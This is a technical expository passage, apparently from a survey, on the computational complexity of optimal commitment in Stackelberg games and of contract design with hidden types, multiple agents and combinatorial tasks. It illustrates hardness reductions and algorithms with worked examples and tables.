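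Their reduction turns the network into a game. With the follower's payoffs in a convenient form, it looks like this:

- The leader has one action for each vertex, so her mixed strategy spreads a total probability of 1 over the vertices. Write $p_v$ for the probability of vertex $v$.
- The follower can cooperate or defect. The leader gets 1 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects, whichever vertex she plays.
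- There is a follower type for each vertex $v$. He gets 1 for defecting. For cooperating, he gets $K$ if the leader plays $v$ and 0 otherwise, so he cooperates if $p_v \ge 1/K$.
- There is also a follower type for each edge. He gets 1 for cooperating. For defecting, he gets $2K/3$ if the leader plays either end of the edge and 0 otherwise, so he cooperates if the two ends have a combined probability of at most $3/(2K)$.
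- If the network has $|V|$ vertices and $|E|$ edges, each edge type has probability $1/(|E|+1)$. The vertex types share the remaining $1/(|E|+1)$ equally.

The leader can then get at least

$$\frac{|E|}{|E|+1} + \frac{K}{|V|(|E|+1)}$$

exactly when the network has an independent set of size $K$.

If there is such a set, she plays each of its vertices with probability $1/K$. The $K$ corresponding vertex types cooperate. All the edge types cooperate too, because no edge has more than one end in the set.

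Conversely, suppose that she reaches the threshold. Every edge type must be cooperating, since losing one would lower her payoff by as much as all the vertex types together could raise it. At least $K$ vertex types must also be cooperating. Each needs a probability of $1/K$, so $K$ of them take up all the probability in her mixed strategy. If an edge joined two of these vertices, their combined probability would be $2/K$, and that edge type would defect. The $K$ vertices are therefore independent.

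For a path of three vertices, $a$–$b$–$c$, with $K = 2$, each of the two edge types has probability 1/3 and each of the three vertex types has probability 1/9, so the threshold is 8/9. The table shows which types cooperate under each of three mixed strategies.

| Type | Probability | $a$ and $c$ evenly | $a$ and $b$ evenly | All three evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge $ab$ | 1/3 | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
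| Edge $bc$ | 1/3 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Vertex $a$ | 1/9 | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| Vertex $b$ | 1/9 | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Vertex $c$ | 1/9 | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Leader's utility | | **8/9** | 5/9 | 6/9 |

Mixing $a$ and $c$ reaches the threshold because they are independent. Mixing $a$ and $b$ satisfies just as many vertex types, but the type for edge $ab$ defects and the leader loses 1/3. If a third edge joined $a$ and $c$, the network would have no independent pair. The threshold would then be 11/12, and the leader could get at most 10/12.

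### Whose type is hidden

Conitzer and Sandholm also considered a leader who has hidden types herself. An example is a firm that does not yet know its own costs and announces in advance what it will do at each level of cost. The follower's preferences are known, and he responds to the firm's average behaviour. They found that the easy and hard cases are then reversed:

| | Only the follower has hidden types | Only the leader has hidden types |
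|---|---|---|
| Best pure commitment | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Best mixed commitment | NP-hard | polynomial time, one LP for each follower action |

A leader who cannot randomise can quickly find her best action against a follower of hidden type by working out how every type would respond to each action. But she may do much worse than she would with a mixed strategy. On the path, the best single vertex gives her only 4/9.

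A leader whose type is hidden from the follower must choose an action for each type she might have. To get the follower to respond as she wants, she may have to accept a worse action for some types, and she wants to lose as little as possible by doing so. If she must pick a single action for each type, choosing where to accept a worse one resembles the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If she can randomise, she can play the worse action only some of the time, and the problem becomes a linear program.

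### How close an approximation can come

An approximate solution to Conitzer and Sandholm's game can be easy to find. On the path, playing all three vertices evenly gives the leader three quarters of the most she could get. On a network with 99 edges, an even mixture earns her at least 0.99 as long as $K$ is at most three quarters of the number of vertices, and she can compute that mixture without finding an independent set.

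*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) removes this easy source of utility. Its game has one type for each of the $n$ vertices and none for the edges. All types are equally likely, and the leader again gets 1 if the follower cooperates. If the leader plays vertex $v$ with probability $p_v$, the type for $v$ expects $n p_v$ from cooperating. From defecting, it expects 1 plus $n^2$ times the probability that the leader plays a neighbour of $v$, so it cooperates only if $p_v \ge 1/n$. In that case, each neighbour's type expects at least $1+n$ from defecting and will not cooperate. The types that cooperate therefore form an independent set, and the leader's utility is the size of that set divided by $n$.

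On the path, mixing $a$ and $c$ evenly now gives her 2/3, while mixing $a$ and $b$ evenly gives her nothing. An algorithm that found nearly optimal strategies would also find independent sets of nearly maximum size, and finding those is NP-hard. Letchford and colleagues conclude that, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee $1/\tau^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the optimum unless P = NP. This rules out, for example, a guarantee of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ of the optimum.

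If the leader's utilities are never negative, she can easily guarantee at least $1/\tau$ of the optimal utility, where $\tau$ is the number of types. For each type, she computes the strategy that would be best if she were certain to face that type. She then evaluates each strategy against the whole population and keeps the best. Each strategy earns at least as much from its own type as the optimal strategy does, so together they earn at least the optimum, and the best of them earns at least $1/\tau$ of it. With 100 types, this guarantees only 1 per cent of the optimum, although the strategy may do far better in a particular game.

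If the leader does not know how likely the types are, she may want the strategy that does best against whichever type is worst for her. This problem cannot be approximated at all. Letchford and colleagues prove this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_4$". The leader has two actions for each of the $n$ variables, one for true and one for false. One type per variable punishes her if she puts a total probability of more than $1/n$ on that variable's two actions, and one type per clause punishes her unless some action that satisfies the clause has probability at least $1/n$. She can therefore avoid punishment from every type only if she puts probability $1/n$ on one value of each variable and these values satisfy every clause. Her worst-case utility is 1 if a satisfying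 assignment exists and 0 if it does not, so an algorithm that guaranteed any positive share of the optimum would solve 3-SAT.

The leader may know only a range for each of the follower's payoffs, rather than a list of possible types. The worst-case problem is still NP-hard, and Letchford and colleagues left open whether it can be approximated. If the same unknown quantity can affect several payoffs, the problem cannot be approximated.

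Hidden types matter in practice because they are a common way to represent uncertainty about an opponent. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) cites the scheduling of checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport as an application. Researchers use mixed-integer programming for such models.

### The best contract for many types

Guruganesh and colleagues show that the principal's problem is APX-hard even if the agent has only five actions. This holds although she has more freedom than a leader who only divides up a total probability of 1, since each payment can be any non-negative number. They reduce from DOMINATING-SET on networks in which no vertex has more than three neighbours. DOMINATING-SET is the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices such that every vertex is either in the set or next to a member of it.

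In their contract problem, each vertex has an outcome worth 1 to the principal, and one additional outcome is worth nothing. Each vertex also has two types of agent, a worker and a volunteer. The worker at $v$ can bring about the outcome of $v$ or of any neighbour at a cost of 1/2, while the volunteer at $v$ brings about the outcome of $v$ for free. The principal cannot tell the types apart, so whenever she pays 1/2 for an outcome to motivate workers, she also pays it to the volunteer who would have produced it anyway.

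She therefore wants to pay for as few outcomes as possible while giving every worker one that he can reach, and these outcomes form a dominating set. If it has size $|S|$ in a network of $N$ vertices, she earns

$$\frac34 - \frac{|S|}{4N}.$$

On the path $a$–$b$–$c$, she should pay for outcome $b$ alone, which all three workers can reach. This earns her 2/3. Paying for $a$ and $c$ also motivates all the workers but earns her only 7/12, and paying for nothing earns her 1/2.

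The proof rules out only very accurate approximations. It shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish instances with an optimum of at least 0.67820 from those with an optimum of at most 0.67802, and therefore to guarantee more than roughly 99.97 per cent of the optimum. *Bayesian Agency* (2021), by Matteo Castiglioni, Alberto Marchesi and Nicola Gatti, proves a much stronger result for types that differ in both their costs and their probabilities. With n types, it is NP-hard to guarantee a share of the optimum that shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

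The problem does not become easier when types differ in only one number. In a single-parameter model, the agent's type is his cost per unit of effort, which scales the cost of every action. *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (Castiglioni et al., 2025) gives a polynomial-time procedure that turns any contract problem with hidden types into a single-parameter one, and turns a good contract for the new problem back into an almost equally good one for the original. A fast algorithm for the single-parameter problem would therefore solve the general one. This is surprising because single-parameter problems are usually much easier in auction design, where the bidders' types are hidden but there is no hidden action.

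A principal who wants a fast method can use a linear contract. She only has to choose the agent's share, so she can find the best linear contract in polynomial time. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, if all types have the same costs, this contract earns her at least a fraction of order $1/(n \log \tau)$ of the largest possible surplus. The loss grows slowly with the number of types $\tau$ but can be large when the number of actions $n$ is large. According to *Bayesian Agency*, linear contracts do surprisingly well compared with other contracts that can be computed in polynomial time.

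### Letting the agent choose from a menu

So far, the principal has offered all types the same terms. She could instead offer a menu of contracts or mixed strategies and let the agent choose, which amounts to asking him his type and giving him the terms intended for it.

In Conitzer and Sandholm's game on the path, a menu of two mixed strategies is enough to make every type cooperate. The first plays $a$ and $c$ with probability 1/2 each, and the second plays $b$ with probability 1/2 and $a$ and $c$ with probability 1/4 each. The type for $b$ chooses the second strategy, and all the others choose the first. No type can get more than 1 from either strategy, so none gains by switching. With this menu, the leader gets 1 instead of 8/9.

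For contracts, the advantage of a menu can be much larger. Guruganesh and colleagues knew of cases in which the best menu earned the principal twice as much as the best single contract. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (2023) shows that this ratio has no fixed limit, because it can grow in proportion to the number of actions.

However, the best menu is also hard to find. The dominating-set reduction works for menus of contracts without any change. For Stackelberg games, *Generalized Principal-Agency* proves that even with a menu, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share of $1/\tau^{1-\varepsilon}$ unless P = NP. The proof again uses one equally likely follower type for each vertex of a network. The leader can either "serve" or "compensate" a vertex, and she gets 1 if the follower works and 0 otherwise. His own utility depends on what she does:

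| Leader's action | Utility of the type for $v$ | Does he work? |
|---|---|---|
| Serves $v$ | 0.1 | yes |
| Compensates $v$ | 1 | no |
| Serves a neighbour of $v$ | 1 | no |
| Anything else | 0.1 | no |

The agent works only if he is sure that the leader is serving $v$. If the menu served two neighbouring types, each would pretend to be the other and get 1 instead of 0.1. The types that work must therefore form an independent set, and the leader compensates the rest so that they do not lie about their type.

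### Why lotteries make the problem easier

Suppose the leader can also use lotteries. The follower reports his type, and she draws a commitment at random from a lottery for that type. She tells him which commitment she has drawn and recommends an action before he acts.

On a triangle, where every vertex is next to both others, a menu without lotteries can serve only one type, so the leader gets 1/3. With lotteries, she can serve each type with probability 1/2 and compensate it with probability 1/2. An agent who reports his type honestly expects (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55. If he pretends to be a neighbour, he gets 1 when she serves the neighbour and 0.1 when she compensates the neighbour, also 0.55 on average. He therefore has no reason to lie, and the leader gets 1/2.

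In general, let $\pi_v$ be the probability that she serves the type for $v$ when he reports truthfully. Honesty requires

$$\pi_u + \pi_v \le 1 \quad \text{for every edge } uv,$$

and the leader's utility is the average of the $\pi_v$. This is a linear program. A menu without lotteries has to satisfy the same inequalities, but each $\pi_v$ must also be 0 or 1, and that requirement turns the LP into the independent-set problem. Allowing lotteries gives the leader more choices and removes the all-or-nothing decisions that made the problem hard.

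*Generalized Principal-Agency* shows that lotteries help in the same way in every problem its general model covers. The principal never needs more than one commitment for each combination of reported type and recommended action. If she had several for the same combination, she could replace them with their average. An honest agent would be just as well off, because his utility is linear in the commitment. An agent who lied would do no better, and might do worse, because he would know less about which commitment he faced when choosing his action. With fifty types and three actions, she has to find at most 150 commitments and their probabilities, instead of solving $7 \times 10^{23}$ linear programs.

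The probabilities multiply the commitments, which would normally make the optimisation difficult. The solution is to treat each product as a single variable. In a Stackelberg game, let $z_s(a,\theta)$ be the probability that, after a report of $\theta$, the leader recommends $a$ and plays $s$. She maximises

$$\sum_\theta \mu(\theta) \sum_{a,s} z_s(a,\theta)\, u_\theta(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a,s} z_s(a,\theta)\, v_\theta(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \max_{b} \sum_s z_s(a,\theta')\, v_\theta(s,b) \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta',$$

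where the variables are non-negative and add up to 1 for each reported type. The left side is what the follower gets by being honest and obedient. The right side is what he gets by claiming to be $\theta'$ and then choosing his best action $b$ after each recommendation. Each maximum can be written as a few linear inequalities, so the whole problem is one LP of polynomial size.

### When the best lottery does not exist

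The same method works for contracts, with payments multiplied by probabilities as the new variables. However, *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (2022), also by Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, shows that the principal may be able to approach an upper limit on its payoff but never reach it.

An optimal contract may not exist if the principal wants to reward one type of agent with a payment that no other type can collect. Suppose the only outcome unique to that type requires an action that is less useful to her than his usual one. She can offer 10 units for that outcome with probability 1/10, or 1,000 units with probability 1/1,000. His expected reward is about the same, but with the larger payment he takes the less useful action less often. She can therefore always do better by raising the payment and offering it less often. No contract is optimal, because the limit would be an infinite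 payment with probability zero, which she cannot offer.

The principal can still get within any $\varepsilon > 0$ of the maximum in polynomial time. *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* proves this with the ellipsoid method, which is slow in practice, while *Generalized Principal-Agency* solves a short series of ordinary convex programs. If the solution contains an infinite payment with probability zero, the second method mixes in a small amount of another mechanism that gives the payment a positive probability. Gan and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. They never occur in Stackelberg games because the leader's probabilities cannot exceed 1. An exact optimum therefore always exists in those games.

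### What lotteries require in practice

The polynomial-time algorithm helps only a principal who can ask the agent for his type before he acts and who is allowed to give different people different terms. Asking is difficult if the agent is a smuggler watching a border post, and an employer bound by a single pay scale must offer everyone the same terms.

The agent also has to trust the lottery, because once he has reported his type, the principal would rather choose the commitment that suits her best than draw one at random. An independent party may have to carry out the draw or check it afterwards. The agent must not be able to change his report after seeing the result.

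With contracts, the principal may also have to promise very large payments. The bound on payments in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ and can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description. A principal with a limited budget could not credibly promise such sums, even if she were unlikely to have to pay them. She could cap payments in the convex program, which would also guarantee that an optimum exists, but she might earn less.

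A principal who cannot meet these conditions must use a single commitment or an ordinary menu, and the algorithm for lotteries does not find the best of these. The table lists the main cases, where $\tau$ is the number of types and $\varepsilon$ is any positive constant.

| What the principal offers | Stackelberg game with hidden follower types | Contract with hidden agent types |
|---|---|---|
| One commitment, fixed number of types | polynomial time | polynomial time |
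| One commitment, any number of types | NP-hard to guarantee a share of $1/\tau^{1-\varepsilon}$; a share of $1/\tau$ is achievable | APX-hard, even with five actions; polynomial time if the number of outcomes is fixed |
| A menu with one commitment for each type | NP-hard to guarantee a share of $1/\tau^{1-\varepsilon}$ | APX-hard, even with five actions |
| A lottery over commitments for each type, with recommended actions | polynomial time, exact optimum | polynomial time, sometimes only to within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum |

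## Why do several agents, or many possible combinations of actions, make the problem hard?

The principal's problem can be hard even when she knows every agent's type, meaning its costs and abilities. This can happen because several agents respond to one another as well as to her, or because there are too many combinations of tasks or team members to check one by one.

### Three players who commit in turn

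Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 paper also covers games in which the players commit one after another. The first player announces a mixed strategy, the second sees it and announces his own, and the third sees both and responds. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the first player's best commitment is NP-hard, by a reduction from BALANCED-VERTEX-COVER. This is the problem of deciding whether a network of $N$ vertices has a set of at most $N/2$ vertices that includes at least one end of every edge.

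In the game, the first two players each have one action for every vertex. They also have the same utility: both get 1 if the third player cooperates and 0 if he does not. With his payoffs in a convenient form, the third player gets 1 for cooperating and has two kinds of alternative, each of which pays him $N/(N-2)$ if it succeeds and 0 if it fails:

- For each edge, he has an action that succeeds if the first player's vertex is not on that edge.
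- For each vertex, he has an action that succeeds if neither of the other players plays that vertex.

If the network has a cover of size $N/2$, the first player picks a vertex uniformly at random from the cover, and the second picks one uniformly at random from the remaining vertices. Each vertex then has one player who picks it with probability $2/N$, so the third player's action against that vertex has an expected payoff of exactly 1. His actions against edges have an expected payoff of at most 1, because every edge has at least one end in the cover, and the first player picks that end with probability $2/N$. None of these actions gives him more than cooperating does, so he cooperates.

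Conversely, he cooperates only if, for every vertex, the probability that someone plays it is at least $2/N$. The two players have a total probability of 2 to spread over $N$ vertices, which is just enough if they have no vertices in common. The first player must therefore play exactly $N/2$ vertices with probability $2/N$ each, and the actions against edges force these vertices to form a cover.

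In a square with corners $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, for example, the first player can mix $a$ and $c$ while the second mixes $b$ and $d$. If the square also has both diagonals, every cover needs three corners. The same strategies leave the diagonal from $b$ to $d$ uncovered, so the third player gets 2 by attacking it and the others get 0. Because the first player's best utility is either 1 or 0, guaranteeing any positive fraction of that utility is as hard as finding an optimal strategy.

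Sauerberg and Oesterheld adapt this reduction to show that the problem remains NP-hard when players can also promise payments. It becomes easy for three players if each must commit to a single action. The leader can then control the second player by threatening that, if he deviates, she will pay the third player an enormous sum to do whatever hurts the second player most. He complies, so she never has to pay. Solving one LP for each combination of actions finds her best commitment. Whether a fast method exists for more than three players is an open question.

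### Finding the agents' equilibrium

Agents who work for the same principal often respond at the same time. The usual prediction is then a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'. There may be several such equilibria, and, as with ties, one can assume that the agents play the one that is best for the principal. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) points out that finding that equilibrium is already NP-hard, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate it unless P = NP.

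Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the principal's problem is hard even when she has only one action and there are only two agents she can pay. Their proof starts from a network whose vertices fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups. The question is whether one can pick $k$ vertices from each group so that every picked vertex has an edge to all the picked vertices in the other group.

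Roughly, each agent chooses a vertex from one group, and both benefit if their vertices share an edge. But if either agent plays any vertex with probability above $1/k$, the other can exploit him, so each must randomize over at least $k$ vertices. An equilibrium that is good for the principal exists only if the network contains the required pattern. She cannot improve her outcome through payments in this game, so the only difficulty is working out what the agents could do.

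Assuming that several agents choose the principal's favourite equilibrium is also much stronger than assuming that a single indifferent agent breaks ties in her favour. A slightly higher payment persuades an indifferent agent, but several agents may be stuck in a bad equilibrium because none of them gains by leaving it on his own. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti, 2018) studies followers who break ties either for or against the leader. In a polymatrix game, every pair of players plays a separate two-player game, and each player's payoff is the sum of his payoffs from these games. Some polymatrix games are equivalent to a game against one follower of unknown type. For instance, fifty followers who interact only with the leader are equivalent to one follower with fifty equally likely types. If the followers also interact with one another,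 the problem is harder, even when everyone must play a pure strategy.

### Private recommendations

Conitzer and Korzhyk avoid the search for the best Nash equilibrium by letting the leader advise the followers. She draws a combination of actions $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ from a distribution $p$ that she has announced, plays $s_1$ herself, and privately recommends $s_i$ to each follower $i$. Her best distribution maximises

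$$\sum_s p(s)\, u_1(s)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{s_{-i}} p(s_i, s_{-i}) \left[ u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \right] \ge 0$$

for every follower $i$, every recommendation $s_i$ and every alternative $s_i'$, where $s_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. The constraint means that a follower who hears $s_i$ cannot gain by playing $s_i'$ instead. Everything is linear in $p$, so this is a single LP. It is the standard description of a correlated equilibrium, except that the leader needs no constraint of her own because she has committed to play her part.

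Their example is a game between the manager of a wildlife refuge, a lion and a photographer. The manager chooses one of two open places. The lion can go to either of them or hide, and the photographer can go to either or stay at home. The manager gets 2 if she is in the same place as the lion, 1 if the lion is in the other open place and 0 if he hides. The lion gets 0 if he meets a human and 1 otherwise. The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for going out without finding him.

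Without recommendations, the lion goes only to a place where he is sure to be alone, so the manager has to commit to the other place. If he used his safe place more than half of the time, the photographer would look for him there. In the best equilibrium, he therefore comes into the open half of the time, and the manager gets 1/2. With recommendations, she tosses a coin to choose her own place, then tells the lion to go to the other one and the photographer to stay at home. The photographer would find the lion only half of the time, so has no reason to go out. The lion always comes into the open, so the manager gets 1.

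This works only if the recommendations are private, because a photographer who overheard the lion's recommendation would know where to find him. How much the leader gains from coordinating her followers depends on the game. For each of several kinds of game, Conitzer and Korzhyk generated 50 examples with 10 actions per player and checked whether the optimal recommendations were correlated. They were correlated in 84 per cent of three-player games with random payoffs and 98 per cent of four-player ones, but never in games where the players want to spread out or match the group's lowest effort.

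Payments add little to the size of the LP. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the leader only needs to pay each agent for obeying a recommendation, which adds one variable for each of that agent's actions. The LP is large because it also has a variable for every combination of the agents' actions. If 20 agents each decide whether to work, there are about a million combinations, and with 50 agents there are about $10^{15}$. The LP can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but with 50 agents the table is too large to write down.

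### Choosing a team

When a principal hires a team, the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, even if each agent only chooses whether to work. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) studies a project that brings the principal 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Agent $i$ can work at a cost of $c_i$ or do nothing. If exactly the agents in a set $S$ work, the project succeeds with probability $f(S)$. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, so she promises each agent $i$ a share $\alpha_i$ of the reward.

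If the rest of the team works, agent $i$ expects $\alpha_i f(S) - c_i$ from working too and $\alpha_i f(S \setminus i)$ from doing nothing. He therefore works if his share is at least

$$\alpha_i = \frac{c_i}{f(i \mid S \setminus i)}, \quad \text{where} \quad f(i \mid S \setminus i) = f(S) - f(S \setminus i)$$

is his marginal contribution, the amount by which his work raises the chance of success. The principal pays each member of the team this minimum and everyone else nothing, so she keeps

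$$g(S) = f(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i f(S).$$

She wants to find the team that maximises $g$. Suppose two candidates add 0.5 and 0.3 to the probability of success, and the first has a cost of 0.1. The table shows her utility for two possible costs of the second.

| Team | Probability of success | Utility if the second agent's cost is 0.06 | Utility if it is 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent alone | 0.5 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
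| Second agent alone | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.8 | **0.48** | 0.32 |

Even if the second agent's work costs him 0.12, it adds 0.3 to the expected reward. But he needs a share of 0.4 to make the work worthwhile, and the principal has to pay it whenever the project succeeds, including when it would have succeeded without him. With both agents working, his expected pay is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, more than the 0.3 he adds. His work also makes her pay the first agent more often, so she is better off without him.

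The problem gets worse when agents can do each other's work. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) gives an example with two agents, where working costs each agent 0.25 and success is worth 1 to the principal. Either agent succeeds alone half of the time, and together they succeed three quarters of the time. An agent working alone needs a share of 0.5, which leaves the principal 0.25 on average. In a team of two, each agent adds only 0.25 to the chance of success, so each would need the entire reward. Dütting and colleagues attribute this to free riding, since the principal must pay an agent more not to rely on his colleagues when his own work matters less.

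Finding the best team is NP-hard even if every agent adds a fixed amount $f_i$. This follows by a reduction from PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. Scale the numbers so that they add up to 1, and for each number $x$ create an agent who contributes $x$ at a cost of $x^2$. To be willing to work, he needs a fraction $x$ of the reward. A team whose numbers add up to $X$ therefore earns the principal $(1-X)X$, which is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only when $X = 1/2$. So she can earn 1/4 if and only if the numbers can be split evenly.

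However, a team with $X = 0.45$ earns 0.2475, or 99 per cent of that maximum. An approximation algorithm can therefore round the contributions. It considers candidates one at a time to find, for each rounded total, the team that reaches it with the smallest combined share, then keeps the best of these teams. With 30 candidates, the algorithm makes 30 guesses about the largest contribution and checks about 90,000 totals for each. This gets it within about 1 per cent of the optimum without checking a billion teams.

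### How the agents' contributions combine

In general, $f$ has a separate value for each of the $2^n$ teams, so an algorithm cannot read them all. Researchers instead count the queries an algorithm makes. A value query returns $f(S)$ for one team $S$. A demand query sets a price for each agent and returns the team $S$ that maximizes $f(S)$ minus its members' prices. How well an algorithm can do depends on how the agents' contributions combine. Many of the examples in the table involve an office that waits for a single call and succeeds if someone can interpret it.

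| Class of $f$ | Example | What a fast algorithm can guarantee | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: each agent adds a fixed amount | Each interpreter speaks one language that nobody else speaks | As close to the optimum as desired | Find the exact optimum, unless P = NP |
| Gross substitutes: at any prices, adding the most profitable agent until none is worth adding finds the best team | Only the most skilled member's work counts | A constant share of the optimum | Find the exact optimum, unless P = NP |
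| Submodular: an agent adds less to a larger team | Interpreters speak several languages, with overlaps | A constant share | Guarantee more than 70 per cent with value queries, unless P = NP |
| XOS: the largest of several additive functions | A team picks the better of two plans | A constant share, with demand queries | Guarantee more than $4n^{-1/6}$ with value queries alone |
| Subadditive: two groups together never achieve more than the sum of what each achieves | One or two of three people succeed half of the time, and all three always succeed | A share of $1/n$, by hiring the best single agent | Guarantee much more than about $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
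| Supermodular: an agent adds more to a larger team | A call needs a chain of two interpreters | No constant share | Guarantee any constant share, unless P = NP |

Every class from additive to subadditive contains the ones above it. Unlike submodular functions, XOS functions allow an agent to become more useful as the team grows. Suppose a designer adds 0.3 to the team's chance of success under one plan, while two engineers add 0.2 each under another. If one engineer joins the designer, the team keeps to the first plan and the engineer adds nothing. If the second engineer then joins, the team switches plans, and its chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

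*Multi-Agent Contracts* proves the constant-share guarantees for submodular and XOS functions. The algorithm first guesses the success probability of the best team, $f(S^*)$, and sets a price of $\frac12\sqrt{c_i f(S^*)}$ for each agent. When no single agent dominates, the demand query at these prices returns a team that succeeds at least half as often as the best one, and each member adds at least his price to the probability of success. This team may need too large a combined share, so the algorithm removes members until the probability of success is only about 1/32 of $f(S^*)$. If the function is submodular, removing a member never lowers the contributions of those who stay.

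The principal can afford the smaller team because each member's contribution $m_i$ is now at least $\sqrt{2c_i f(S)}$, so each member's share $c_i/m_i$ is at most $m_i/(2f(S))$. The contributions add up to no more than $f(S)$, so the shares add up to no more than one half. In Feldman's outline of the proof, the result is at least 1/128 of the optimum. The guarantee is called "constant" because it does not shrink as the number of candidates grows, though it may be below 1 per cent.

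*On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) gives the 70 per cent limit for submodular functions and the limit of $4n^{-1/6}$ for XOS functions, where $n$ is the number of candidates. The XOS limit is above 1 when there are fewer than 4,096 candidates, so it does not restrict the guarantee for teams of ordinary size. With a million candidates, it rules out a guarantee above 40 per cent.

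The problem remains hard for submodular functions even with demand queries. Feldman describes a later proof that uses a function with a hidden team of about a fifth of the candidates. This team is slightly cheaper to motivate than others of its size, and any contract close enough to the optimum must include many of its members. An algorithm that makes fewer than exponentially many queries almost never finds them.

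The choice among equilibria matters less here than in general games. For submodular functions, the agents' equilibrium is essentially unique under mild assumptions. For submodular and XOS functions, correlated recommendations can raise the principal's utility by at most a constant factor.

### One agent with many tasks

Suppose that one agent can carry out any combination of $n$ tasks. The principal chooses only the share $\alpha$ of the reward that the agent receives if the project succeeds. The agent then chooses the set of tasks $S$ that maximises $\alpha f(S)$ minus the total cost of those tasks, where $f(S)$ is the probability of success. In an additive example from Feldman's survey, three tasks add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to this probability at costs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent takes on each task once $\alpha$ reaches the task's cost divided by its contribution.

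| Agent's share | Tasks | Probability of success | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | **0.25** |
| 4/5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.20 |

The principal needs to check only these three shares, because any share in between costs her more without changing what the agent does. Choosing a team with the same contributions is harder, because she can set a separate share for each member and leave anyone out.

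With gross substitutes, the agent may drop a task as his share rises and take it up again at a higher share. In another of Feldman's examples, he does task 1 when his share reaches 0.05, replaces it with task 2 at 0.1, adds task 1 again at 0.25, and adds task 3 at 0.5. He never switches more than about $n^2$ times, and the greedy rule gives his choice at every share. With supermodular functions, a higher share only adds tasks, so there are at most $n$ switches. The principal can find the exact optimum in polynomial time in both cases, although supermodular functions were the worst case for teams.

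The problem is hard even with a single agent when the reward function is submodular. Each of the $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of tasks can be the agent's best choice at some share of the reward, and predicting that choice from value queries is NP-hard. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* shows that, unless P = NP, the principal cannot guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum with value queries. However, if she cannot compute the agent's best response, he probably cannot either.

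If the principal can make demand queries, she can find out what the agent would do at share $\alpha$, because a query with prices $c_i/\alpha$ returns exactly that. She can then get within any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with a number of queries proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon$, as long as extra tasks never lower the chance of success. But *When Contracts Get Complex* (2024) proves that, for submodular functions, finding the exact optimum takes exponentially many demand queries.

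The proof builds a function for which exponentially many shares, each leading to a different set of tasks, give the principal the same utility. It then makes one of these sets slightly better for her. Each demand query provides information about only a small number of sets, so she needs exponentially many queries to find the better one. This result does not depend on P ≠ NP, because it bounds the number of queries, not the time needed to process the answers.

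### Adding a budget

If several agents each have several tasks, an algorithm that uses value and demand queries can still guarantee the principal a constant share of the optimum for submodular functions. Feldman reports that this guarantee holds in every equilibrium of the contract the algorithm finds, so the agents need not coordinate on the equilibrium the principal prefers. But if one agent does less, another may respond by doing less too, which does not happen when each agent simply works or does nothing.

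*One Action Too Many* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) shows that this interaction prevents efficient approximation when the principal may give away at most a fraction $B < 1$ of the reward. For submodular functions, no algorithm that makes polynomially many value and demand queries can then guarantee any positive share of the optimum.

In this construction, all agents but one either work or do nothing. The remaining agent can choose a good action or a bad one, and the project will almost certainly fail unless he chooses the good one. The principal can motivate him within her budget only if one specific half of the other agents works and the other half does nothing. If she finds that half, she earns at least $(1-B)/2$; otherwise she earns almost nothing. With 40 other agents, she would have to find the right group among about 138 billion possible groups of 20.

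A constant share is impossible only when the budget, the extra action and a general submodular function are combined. With gross substitutes, for example, an agent never does less because others have cut back, and Feldman and colleagues obtain a constant share within any budget using only value queries. For additive functions, they get as close to the optimum as desired.

### Too many outcomes to list

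Even with one agent and few actions, the problem can be hard if the principal sees very detailed results. *The Complexity of Contracts* considers a company that hires an agent to sell $m$ products. Each of his $n$ strategies sells each product with some probability, independently of the others. The company sees which products he sold and can set a different payment for each combination. With 30 products there are about a billion possible combinations, so the usual LP has about a billion payment variables, even though 30 probabilities fully describe each strategy.

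An optimal contract never needs to pay for more than $n-1$ outcomes, so the company could write it down easily, but finding those outcomes is hard. If the agent has only two strategies, the company pays for the outcome that best distinguishes the strategy it wants from the other, and it can find this outcome by considering each product separately. Suppose the desired strategy sells product A with probability 0.8 and product B with probability 0.3, while the alternative sells them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The company then pays when A sells and B does not, because this outcome is 3.5 times as likely under the desired strategy.

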